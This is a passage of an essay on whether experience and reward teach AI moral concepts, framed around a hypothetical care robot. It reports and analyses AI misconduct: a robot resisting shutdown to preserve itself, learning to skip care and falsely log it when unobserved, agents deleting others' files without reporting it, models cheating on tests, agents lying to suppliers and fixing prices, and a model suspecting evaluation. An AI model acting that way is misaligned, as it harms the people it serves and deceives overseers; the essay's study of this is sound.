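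Asimov described the difficulty in his 1942 story "Runaround", which Sermanet and colleagues retell. A robot is ordered to fetch a fuel that people need, but it also has a rule to protect itself. The danger near the fuel exactly offsets the order, so the robot runs in circles around the pool until a man puts himself in danger and a stronger rule takes over. Asimov's robot at least had its priorities in a fixed order. If a robot uses a weighted sum instead, a large enough threat to itself can outweigh a moderate need of the resident's.

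An ordinary robot might resist being switched off because it has a job to finish, but a robot whose basic aim is to keep itself going would have a reason to resist even with nothing left to do. Homeostatic needs can at least be satisfied. In Yoshida and Man's corridor, too much energy is as bad as too little, so an agent at its ideal level gains nothing by hoarding more. This limits what a vulnerable machine would try to acquire, but it would still try to keep itself running. Man and Damasio rely on empathy to make such a machine safe, so people's safety would depend on the designers getting the coupling right.

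The other worry is that a machine that really felt its needs could suffer when they went unmet. This isn't a concern for an agent whose hunger is just the number 2.996, but Man and Damasio hope to build robots with something equivalent to feeling. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because copies of a suffering machine could multiply quickly.

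Designers might answer that they need only the function of pain, not the experience. They would then have to give up one of the more appealing arguments for vulnerable machines, that a robot would understand a resident's pain because it knew what pain was like. They could still argue that having states such as drives makes a robot better at detecting and responding to her pain. But they could also try a machine that has no needs of its own and is driven only by other people's. Yoshida and Man gave the possessor a drive of its own in all four conditions, so they didn't test whether such a machine would be any worse at helping.

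## What can an agent learn about right and wrong from the results of its actions?

A care robot can learn that people resent broken promises by reading about it, or by breaking a promise and seeing how people react. Supporters of embodiment expect learning from interaction to give the robot a deeper grasp of promising than reading would. Critics expect it to teach the robot which actions bring reward and punishment, which may not be the same as learning which actions are right and wrong.

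### What acting adds to watching

Acting can help a learner separate causes from coincidences. Suppose the nursing home's records show that residents stayed calm in 76% of washes with the bathroom door closed and in 44% of washes with it open. A robot that learned from these records might conclude that a closed door calms people. But suppose experienced aides close the door nine times out of ten and new aides once in ten, while residents stay calm with experienced aides 80% of the time and with new ones 40% of the time, whatever the door is doing. If each group does half the washes, the aides' habits produce the whole difference:

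Door closed: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

Door open: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%

A robot that did the washing itself and tossed a coin to decide whether to close the door would find that the door made no difference, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the washer's skill. A careful reader of the records could also discover this, but only if the records named the aides.

A robot can also choose which cases to learn from. It may already know that shouting to a resident about a clean pad across the dining room humiliates her, and that asking about it in her bedroom doesn't. If it is unsure whether murmuring the question at the table would humiliate her, it can try that and watch her face. Afterwards she or a nurse can correct any mistake it made, whereas a book can warn only against mistakes its author thought of.

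The philosopher Peter Railton thinks human moral intuition owes a great deal to experience of this kind. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he argues that people's emotional responses contain expectations about how an action will turn out, which people revise when they prove wrong. An aide's unease about a joke may therefore draw on hundreds of earlier jokes. Railton has also suggested that artificial agents could learn to respond to ethically relevant features in a similar way, without anyone first giving them a complete moral theory.

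The coin toss shows a problem with this proposal. The robot can use it to learn what makes residents calm, but a resident who has given up complaining is also calm, and she may still want the door closed very much. The robot can learn this from results only if what she wants affects some result it can observe.

### Rewards from the world

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. Silver and Sutton, both pioneers of reinforcement learning, want rewards to come from "grounded" signals, which measure what happened in the world. Their examples include costs, exam results, health metrics, likes, pain and pleasure, and hunger, the signal that Yoshida and Man used.

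A measurement can correct a rater's opinion. A rater might approve the robot's plan to turn a bedridden resident every six hours, but a skin check a few days later could show a pressure sore.

No single measurement captures everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal. If somebody asks for help getting fitter, the network might compute a reward from heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The network would then be adjusted based on how satisfied the user is, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

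This could work well for pressure sores. But nothing on the list measures humiliation, and a resident's pulse can race from shame or from just having walked to the window. For most ethical concepts, the robot would depend on the part of the scheme where people say whether they are satisfied.

### Learning a taboo

People also teach one another through sanctions. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation of this in which eight agents roam a grid and earn 4 points for each berry they eat. One kind of berry is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when it reduces the value of later berries to 1 point. By then the agent may have eaten many other berries, so it can't easily learn which one was poisonous.

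In some runs, Köster and colleagues made the poisonous berry taboo. Eating one marked an agent with a change of colour that the others could see but it couldn't. Any agent could fire a beam that took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target, but hitting a marked agent also earned the shooter 35, for a net gain of 15. The mark stayed until another agent punished the offender.

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries only when eating them was taboo, and they became good at punishing offenders first. Among the 15 populations with only this taboo, those that punished more early in training spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). The agents avoided poison better still when a harmless berry was also taboo, because the extra offences gave them more practice at punishing. This "silly rule" also raised the group's total earnings, but only in the middle stages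 of training.

These results support the idea that a learner needs others, since the agents learned from sanctions what they couldn't learn from being poisoned. But the agents didn't learn why the rule mattered. An agent that hasn't worked out how the poison works has the same reason to avoid both taboo berries, because eating either one gets it shot. Similarly, if nurses reprimanded the care robot equally for shouting about a pad and for wearing the wrong colour apron, the reprimands alone would give it no reason to think one worse than the other.

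The agents avoided taboo berries even when nobody was there to punish them. Köster and colleagues tested this by putting single agents in a room that was empty except for one berry. The agents weren't learning during this test, so it doesn't show how long the habit would have lasted.

### Training a model not to betray

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used rewards to teach two ideas from moral philosophy to Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model from Google. The model played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player cooperates or defects.

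| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3 points each | Model 0, opponent 4 |
| Model defects | Model 4, opponent 0 | 1 point each |

Defecting earns the model one more point in a round than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. To keep the model from relying on earlier training text about this famous game, Tennant and colleagues called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned prisoners or cooperation. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit for tat, copying the model's previous move. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of five games each.

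| Type of reward | What the model received | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Its own points | To defect |
| Deontological (based on duty) | −3 for defecting against a player that had just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Hardly ever to do that, and to prefer cooperating |
| Utilitarian (based on total welfare) | Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Game and deontological | Its own points, minus the same penalty | To cooperate about half the time, while avoiding that betrayal |

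When trained on the game's own payoffs, the model learned to defect. This was poor play even by selfish standards, because against a tit-for-tat opponent, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, while steady defection earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. Tennant and colleagues wrote the moral rewards themselves, much as Yoshida and Man supplied the motive for helping. Training on those rewards was effective, however. Models that spent 500 episodes learning to play selfishly and another 500 on a moral reward ended up playing much like models trained only on the moral reward.

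Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the moves. The deontological models still almost never defected against a player that had just cooperated. The utilitarian models cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where defecting gives the players a higher total score. Cooperating had always raised the total in training, so these models seem to have learned to cooperate rather than to raise the total.

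Another test kept the original action names but swapped their meanings, and the models couldn't adjust. Part of what they had learned was tied to the string "action1". Harnad worried about symbols that connect only to other symbols. Here a symbol became connected to results, but the model still didn't form a flexible concept from it.

### How far the lessons carry

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned something general. It also criticises such experiments for assessing only the final choice, and proposes rewarding the model's reasoning as well. *Pedagogical Games* reports transfer to unrelated settings, where a model trained only on games described in numbers, without any moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions.

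The transfer appeared after repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. Two-player reciprocity games, like the one Tennant and colleagues used, didn't produce it. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model. If this holds up, which experiences an agent has matters more than how many.

A model may be able to acquire such preferences without trying anything itself. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a selfish agent and a moral agent would each do in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, then trains GPT-4o to copy the answers. An agent's choices can also change without further training. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), ordinary agents' contributions to a public goods game rose from 58.5 to 73.4 as four agents trained to cooperate joined them.

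### A shortcut that pays at night

A care plan requires a robot to turn a bedridden resident every two hours to prevent pressure sores. The robot can save time by skipping a turn and recording it as done. Suppose the time saved adds 1 to the robot's reward and a reprimand subtracts 5. If *p* is the chance that a nurse notices and reprimands it, the expected reward from skipping the turn is 1 − 5*p*.

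By day, with *p* = 0.9: 1 − 4.5 = −3.5

By night, with *p* = 0.05: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

The robot learns to turn her during the day but not at night. Its calculation leaves out her pain, and harming her gives it a better result whenever the chance of being noticed is below 0.2. It therefore learns only to avoid being seen harming her.

Harsher penalties are of limited help because they also give the robot more reason to hide. The penalty for a reprimand would have to exceed 20 for the shortcut not to be worth taking at night. With a penalty of 5, lowering the robot's chance of being noticed from 0.9 to 0.05 reduces its expected penalty by 4.25. With a penalty of 25, the same change reduces it by 21.25, so the robot has much more to gain by learning which corridors the nurses use.

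A robot that couldn't tell day from night, and worked equally in both, would learn to behave better. Its average chance of being noticed would be 0.475 and the shortcut would be worth about −1.4, so it would turn her every time. The better an agent can tell situations apart, the more closely it can fit its conduct to the feedback, including the gaps in the feedback.

The mark in Köster's simulation closed one such gap, because an agent that ate a taboo berry in private could still be punished for it later. Silver and Sutton's grounded signals could do something similar. If a robot lost reward when the patient developed sores, it would have a reason to turn her at night even when no nurse was watching. But checking her skin would not reveal whether the robot had mocked her in private.

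### What the reward leaves out

We can test for this kind of lesson by removing the punishment. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes following a norm for its own sake from following it for its benefits, and suggests measuring the difference by how much a person's compliance depends on outside reward. A robot that turns the resident equally often in both shifts shows little such dependence.

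*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison using a model with 120 billion parameters. The researchers trained up to nine copies of the model to work together as an organisation, with one reward for the group's results. At several points in training, they also had it play a public goods game. When players could punish one another, they gave 94–97% of their money throughout training. Without punishment, giving peaked at 81%, fell to 31% and recovered to about 50%. Late in training, often nobody gave anything in the final round.

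The cooperation seems to depend on enforcement, but the model's written reasoning did not become more openly selfish. In a related game, its reasoning expressed increasing concern that others wouldn't do their part. Declining to give when nobody else gives can be either fair or selfish, so the drop in giving doesn't show which motive the model had.

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether agents would join a cyberattack that could get them credit for an impossible task. The agents refused throughout training. Early on, an agent reported the plan to the human evaluators in 77% of runs, but by the end none did. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting stopped because training never rewarded telling anyone outside the organisation, though they haven't isolated the cause. In another scenario, about an unsafe product, reporting fell and then largely recovered. A care robot with the same habits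 would refuse to handle a resident roughly, but might not tell her family if an aide handled her that way.

### Agents that cheat

Reward hacking is earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, as the robot does when it records a turn it skipped. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat in this way on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

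The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal, and Gray Swan lists 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon. So learning from reward doesn't have to produce a model that cheats habitually. But even the lowest rate would matter in a nursing home. If the robot did 50 tasks a day where cheating was as tempting as in these scenarios, a 0.8% rate would mean a dishonest shortcut every two or three days.

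Models can cheat while knowing the rules. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted actions that broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests, without having told any model to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models broke the rules, and when testers asked them about it afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. In those cases, like the amoralist, it applied the concept correctly but didn't act on it.

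### Bad habits spread, and so do good ones

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) groups this with other findings in which training on one narrow kind of misconduct led models to deceive people, give harmful advice or sabotage safety research. One explanation is that the training favours a certain sort of character, which then affects everything the model does. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a similar warning about Gray Swan's results.

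If character spreads in this way, a robot that got away with skipping turns might also start lying about promises. Supporters of learning from interaction can reply that good conduct should spread the same way, and Jagadeesh and colleagues found that it does. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement training with invented conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 outside tests and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher.

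Another model was trained only on conversations about health, and it improved on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. On a test of whether models cheat at impossible programming tasks, it scored 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the comparison model (higher is better). The training left plenty of room for improvement, but it helped in situations that the rewards had never covered.

The models in these experiments learned from scores on written answers, and no patient got better or worse from following their advice. The experiments show that feedback can shape a model's character broadly, but they give no evidence that the model must have a body or live with the results of its actions for this to happen.

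### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will learn mainly by reinforcement, but thinks their plan for rewarding such systems would end in disaster. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes imagines a user who asks to get fitter. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise endlessly. Similarly, an agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

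Silver has suggested that a system with the overall goal of human well-being would notice when people showed distress and change course. Byrnes answers that such a system could get more reward by making people show more signs of happiness, whether or not they were happier. Using user feedback to choose between reward functions doesn't help either if all the available functions are dangerous to maximise.

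Byrnes also argues that an agent can learn how people behave by watching them without gaining a reason to do the same. Suppose an agent watches Ahmed stand in a queue and get ice cream. It learns what Ahmed wants, how queues work and that nobody minds. It has no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream. Most people also feel some desire to do as others do, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. If honesty benefited an agent without such drives in 95% of cases, the agent would be honest in those cases but wouldn't extend the habit to the other 5%.

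Byrnes says this argument applies only partly to today's language models, because they pick up human habits from text without needing any reason to imitate people. Byrnes therefore thinks their apparent niceness is some evidence that they are nice. This is a problem for the strong claim because, on Byrnes's account, learning from text makes current models fairly considerate, and replacing text with experience would remove the main reason to trust them.

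One reader replied that if reinforcement can teach a model that correct mathematics is good, it can also teach that flagrant lying and cheating are bad. Developers would then keep catching and correcting faults, as they do now. The low cheating rates of some current models support this reply. Byrnes also expects correction to work for a while, but to fail once an agent can foresee it and hide what it is doing. Low rates in current models can't refute that prediction, because it concerns much more capable models and because Gray Swan can count only the cheating it detects.

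### Reasons and other people's aims

A reprimand recorded only as a reward of −5 gives the robot very little information. If the nurse adds, "You left her lying on a sore hip", the robot has a reason that also applies on the night shift. *Experience Is More Than Reward* makes this point against Silver and Sutton, arguing that their account neglects how much people learn from one another through language. Words also make punishment among people more effective. *Punish and Voice* found that punishment increased cooperation when it came with a message about the norm.

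A model can learn different things from the same reward depending on what it is told. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when they told their model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear. What the model learned seems to have depended on how it interpreted cheating, and that interpretation came from language.

The robot could also treat a reprimand as evidence about what the nurse wants. Say she scolds it for announcing that a resident needs a clean pad, and it thinks she is equally likely to object to the noise or to exposing the resident's need. It asks whether it may leave a written note on the dining table instead. She would say no with probability 0.9 if she objects to exposure and 0.1 if she objects to noise. She says no, so the probability that she objects to exposure rises from 0.5 to 0.45 ÷ (0.45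 + 0.05) = 0.9. The robot can now infer that a message to the whole family would be wrong, even though nobody has punished it for sending one.

Byrnes's point about the queue still applies, because a robot that only wanted to avoid reprimands could use the same inference to predict which messages the nurse would never find out about. Explanation and inference can therefore teach the robot much of what it doesn't understand, but to have the right motive it must also give some weight to what the nurse and the resident want. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that this will be hard to specify in future systems because engineers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. Jagadeesh and colleagues came closer to using ordinary language by pairing each conversation with a description of what a good answer should do, though a capable agent might learn to satisfy the grader instead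 of the description.

### Other people's results, written down

Text also records the consequences of actions. It includes diaries, court judgments, apologies and complaints to nursing homes, and covers many more actions than any robot could try. In Köster's simulation, the agents trained for hundreds of millions of steps and still had no way to tell whether a berry was poisonous or only forbidden by a silly rule. A sentence saying that pink berries make you ill later would have given them both the rule and the reason for it.

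Some of the most useful records come from people who would never have given the robot any feedback. A resident who depends on the robot for her meals may be afraid to complain, but a former resident can describe in a memoir what she hid from her carers. When the robot takes the shortcut at night, it sees nothing bad happen, so it would learn more from a nurse's account of finding the sore.

Written records can also be faulty, either because they mislead about causes, as the bathroom records did, or because they are out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of a machine trained on children's stories from ten or twenty years ago, which may reflect ideas about parenting that people have since dropped. Written records don't show how this resident likes to be washed, either. The robot gets general knowledge and some outdated assumptions from reading, and interaction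 can correct those assumptions if the people around it are able to speak up.

### Who pays for the lesson?

An agent that learns about harm by causing it has to harm people in order to learn. The coin toss that settled the question about the bathroom door also left the door open on half the residents. Tennant's model played 5,000 games while learning not to betray a partner, and nobody would let a care robot break promises on that scale.

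Rare harms make this worse. If the robot tries a joke on *n* residents and upsets none of them, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the joke upsets fewer than about 3 in *n*. To show that the joke upsets fewer than one resident in a hundred, the robot would have to tell it to about 300 residents without upsetting any. If the joke actually upsets one in twenty, telling it to 300 residents will upset about fifteen of them.

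Training in simulation avoids harming residents, but a simulation includes only the harms that somebody thought to put in. Nursing students also have to learn without hurting patients, so they read, practise on dummies and on one another, and then work beside somebody who can stop them. A robot could learn in the same order and experiment only with choices that can't do much damage. It can also ask a resident whether she wants the door closed, which burdens her less than any experiment if it asks in private.

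## What do persistent memory and a long time horizon add?

If a resident tells the care robot in private that she wants the bathroom door closed, she will expect it to remember the next morning. If it asks her every day, the question becomes embarrassing. Ordinary tact therefore requires some memory. A few ethical concepts require more, because they apply only where people share a past or expect a future together.

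### Concepts that look backwards and forwards

A promise, like the robot's about the garden on Thursday, is made on one day and kept or broken on a later one. Trust grows out of many kept promises, and betrayal depends on trust. A stranger who reads a resident's letters invades her privacy, but a friend she trusted with the key to her desk would also betray her by reading them.

Regret concerns one's own past. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, which no bystander feels, however sorry. Forgiveness requires memory too, since nobody can forgive a wrong they have forgotten. The robot hasn't forgiven a nurse for an insult if a technician has simply deleted its record of the insult.

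As the studies of amnesia suggest, a system can apply these concepts to other people without a past of its own, as long as someone supplies the history. But it needs its own memory when it is one of the parties.

Even then, the memory need not belong to a single continuous agent. If two robots share a record and the one that promised the trip is in the workshop on Thursday, the other can read the promise and take her. Hospitals and pension funds keep promises this way long after the staff who made them have left. Regret is harder to transfer from one agent to another. A language model reads both its own log and another robot's log as text, and the only difference between them may be a label identifying which robot acted.

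### What Aristotle thought the young were missing

In Book VI, chapter 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that young people become good at geometry but don't seem to acquire practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to act. He explains that practical wisdom concerns particular cases as well as general rules, and that people learn about particulars through experience, which takes a long time to gain. Mathematics deals in abstractions, so a clever boy can master it with little experience. In philosophy and natural science, Aristotle adds, the young can say the right words without conviction.

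Aristotle gives an example of why particulars matter. Someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, won't make anyone healthy, and someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do better. Similarly, a robot that knows it must protect residents' dignity won't manage to do so if it doesn't know which remarks threaten their dignity.

Today's models fit this description well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics. But when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had models score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. The article suggests that this is because software can check a proof at once, while success in other work is hard to define or slow to appear, which leaves less to train on. If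 this explanation is right, a longer life would help models only if it gave them more clear feedback.

Models have plenty of recorded particulars, since they have read about a great many lives. Could these records replace experience? Aristotle gives some support to each side. Later in Book VI he advises listening to the unproved sayings of old and experienced people as carefully as to proofs, because experience has given them an eye for what is right. If such sayings can guide someone who lacks that eye, written experience has some value. But a saying leaves out whatever the speaker didn't notice or thought too obvious to mention. A nurse's note might read "refused bath, settled later" and omit the tone of voice that made the resident refuse.

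In Book VII Aristotle says that beginners can string together the phrases of a science before they know it, because the knowledge has to grow into them. He doesn't specify whose experience the learner must absorb. Training on text changes a model's weights, so other people's experience can in this sense grow into it. But anything that happened after its training ended, including everything it has been through with this resident, has not grown into it.

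### A line in a file and a change in the agent

On its own, a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues describe three kinds of remedy. The harness can put the whole history into the model's context window, the text it can process at once, and compress older parts when the window fills up. It can also write notes to an explicit store and fetch relevant ones later. Or developers can finetune the model, training its weights further on what happened.

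Each can lose the promise about the garden. Compression might shorten Monday's conversation to "resident enjoys the garden", which keeps her preference but drops the robot's commitment. With a store, the harness has to fetch the right note at the right moment. If a nurse asks on Thursday for help with the laundry, a search for notes about laundry won't find the one about the garden, though a dated reminder would bring it up. Finetuning could make the robot better at keeping promises in general, but it is a poor way to record a single appointment.

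A note gives the robot a fact to which it can apply a concept it already has. Changing the robot's weights can alter the concept itself, by changing which cases the robot treats as alike or what it notices without being asked. After a year of corrections, a robot whose weights had changed might sense that a new resident is about to be embarrassed. A robot with unchanged weights would first have to retrieve a similar old case, and it is hard to specify what makes two cases of humiliation similar.

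The division isn't perfectly sharp. A note saying "Don't mention washing when she has visitors, because she feels like a child" gives a reason that also applies to other residents, so a robot that reads it before every visit has learned something general. Still, a store with dated reminders provides most of what an AI needs for promises, while learning in the weights helps more with humiliation.

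### When it pays to keep faith

Memory also lets people respond to what the robot has done. The standard model of this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the robot washes a resident once a day. It can take proper time over the wash or cut it short, and she can help by shifting her weight or leave the robot to do all the work.

| | Resident cooperates | Resident defects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 3 each | Robot 0, resident 5 |
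| Robot defects | Robot 5, resident 0 | 1 each |

On any single day, each does better by defecting. But suppose each follows a strategy that never forgives: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that tomorrow's payoff has today. Then the robot can expect:

Always cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Defecting from today: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

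Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which gives:

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14, so the robot does better by cooperating. If δ falls to 0.2, cooperating is worth only 3.75 against 5.25 for defecting, so a robot that discounts the future this heavily cuts the wash short.

Forgiveness raises the minimum δ needed to sustain cooperation. Defecting gains the robot 2 today but loses it 2 on each later day that cooperation is suspended. If both resume cooperating after two days, deterring defection requires 2δ + 2δ² ≥ 2, or δ of at least about 0.62. If they resume after one day, no δ below 1 is enough. But if the pair never forgives, a single accident can end cooperation permanently. If something that looks like defection happens by mistake on 5% of days, the chance of getting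 through thirty days without a permanent breakdown is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. People manage better because they can tell a nurse's emergency from a broken promise, a difference the table doesn't represent.

The calculation also assumes that she remembers. Suppose there is only a chance *m* that she recalls being cheated, and that otherwise she carries on as before. Defecting still gains 2, but its expected cost falls to *m* × 2δ/(1 − δ), so the threshold becomes:

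δ ≥ 1/(1 + m)

This is 0.5 again if she always remembers, and 0.8 if she remembers a quarter of the time. If she never remembers, the robot always gains by cheating her. The factor δ can also stand for the chance that there will be another day. A robot that cooperated only for these reasons would treat residents worst when they had dementia or were in their last week of life.

That makes the robot's promise-keeping a matter of prudence. Its calculation doesn't include her welfare, and it leaves the people with the strongest claim to care unprotected. Prudence may still be how a practice of promising starts. David Hume thought that self-interest first obliges people to keep promises and that moral feeling joins it later. In the repeated game, memory and a long future are enough to produce self-interested promise-keeping, but nothing in the game produces the moral feeling.

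### A harm a thousand steps away

Discounting has worse effects when the harm is slow to arrive. At the discount of 0.99 per step that Yoshida and Man gave their agents, a harm 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the robot takes one step a minute, 1,000 steps is less than 17 hours. An immediate loss of 1,000 points would count as a loss of only 0.04 points if it came that much later.

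There are 4,320 minutes between Monday morning and Thursday morning, so on Monday the resident's disappointment about the garden would have a weight of roughly 10⁻¹⁹. The robot would need a discount factor of about 0.99984 for the disappointment to count half as much on Monday as on Thursday.

Engineers can choose such a discount factor, or let each step cover an hour or a day. Learning then gets harder, because thousands of actions come between cause and effect, and any of them might seem to be the cause. Köster's agents could not trace a poison that took only 100 steps to act. If the training episode ends on Tuesday, Thursday's disappointment is never included in the sum, whatever the discount factor.

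There is also a moral objection, which the economist Frank Ramsey made in 1928 when he called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments merely because they are later. The resident will mind on Thursday just as much as she would have minded on Monday. A robot does have reason to discount a harm that may never happen, but because the harm is uncertain rather than because it comes later.

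An agent that can reason can get around the problem by predicting what its choice will lead to. On Thursday morning, it can think that if it goes to the laundry, she will be sitting by the door in her coat, and decide on that basis. It does not need to have been punished for a broken promise three days after making one. In this sense, a model trained on text can consider long-term consequences without having lived through a long period itself.

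Living through what follows lets the robot check its forecast. It might predict that she will have forgotten about the garden by Friday. Three weeks later, a nurse remarks that she no longer asks for anything. Only an agent that is still there and has a record of the missed trip can connect it to the nurse's remark.

### Inherited strategies and a shared lake

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether a shared past could make language models cooperate by having agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, the program pairs agents at random. One agent in each pair, the donor, sees information about the other's reputation and then decides how many units to give up. The recipient gets twice that number. Agents alternate between the two roles from round to round. At the end, the better-scoring half survive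 into the next generation, where the newcomers receive strategies from earlier players.

Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with much higher scores than groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups running on GPT-4o. All three had the same access to reputations and inherited advice, so this kind of memory made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. The advice was passed on in words, and no agent needed to have been present when its group learned the lesson. Every agent also had instructions to maximise its own units, so this is another case of prudence.

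*GovSim*, the simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), is about harm that builds up slowly. Five agents running on the same model share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and decide each month how much to take. If a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish and whatever is left doubles each month, the agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If they each take 15 tonnes in the first month, the remaining 25 tonnes grow to only 50, and taking 10 each the next month empties the lake.

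All but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best survived in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was essential. Most failures occurred because the agents could not work out how their own catches would affect the group in the long run. Prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same improved results considerably, so moral reasoning helped where months of shared history had not. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that large models could cooperate sustainably with or without the prompt, while small ones failed without it.

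Those models are now old. Later studies, including several cited in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), moved on to reputations, sanctions and elected leaders. These let a group retain information that its members would otherwise have to remember themselves.

### A year behind a vending machine

The longest agent histories come from Andon Labs, which has AI agents run businesses. The Decoder reported that every model had some runs that went wrong in the company's original 2025 simulation. An agent would believe that an order had arrived when it hadn't, then abandon the job or fall into a "meltdown" loop. These breakdowns occurred whatever the size of the context window, so more room for memories didn't prevent them.

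Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent has tools for notes and reminders. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The agent is told that only the bank balance at the end of the year counts. In a variant called the arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

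By September 2026, leading models could keep the business going all year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows how some of them ran it.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
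| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds; rejected collusion about thirty times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so these lies were not lapses of memory. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 used its accurate record of the prices it had paid to calculate false ones, multiplying the real prices by about 0.79. It then told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices for months, though that relationship had lasted about three weeks.

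Agents also broke their promises in an earlier contest. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, and that GPT-5.6 Sol talked rivals into a minimum price and then undercut them. Nobody should make or keep an agreement to fix prices, so the wrong in that case lies mainly in the deception. But the agents deceived one another even though they had a long memory and a year of dealings ahead of them.

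One reason may be that the lies were safe to tell. A supplier who matches an invented quote has no obvious way to find out, so the agent is in the same position as a robot dealing with a resident who can't remember. The instructions also pushed the agent towards profit. Yet GPT-6 Astra had the same instructions and the same year, told no lies and made the most money, so the difference between it and GPT-6 Sol must lie in the models themselves.

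An agent may also not regard a simulated year as a real past. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled reading the paper about the test. The model suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. An agent that thinks its customers aren't real has little reason to regret how it treated them.

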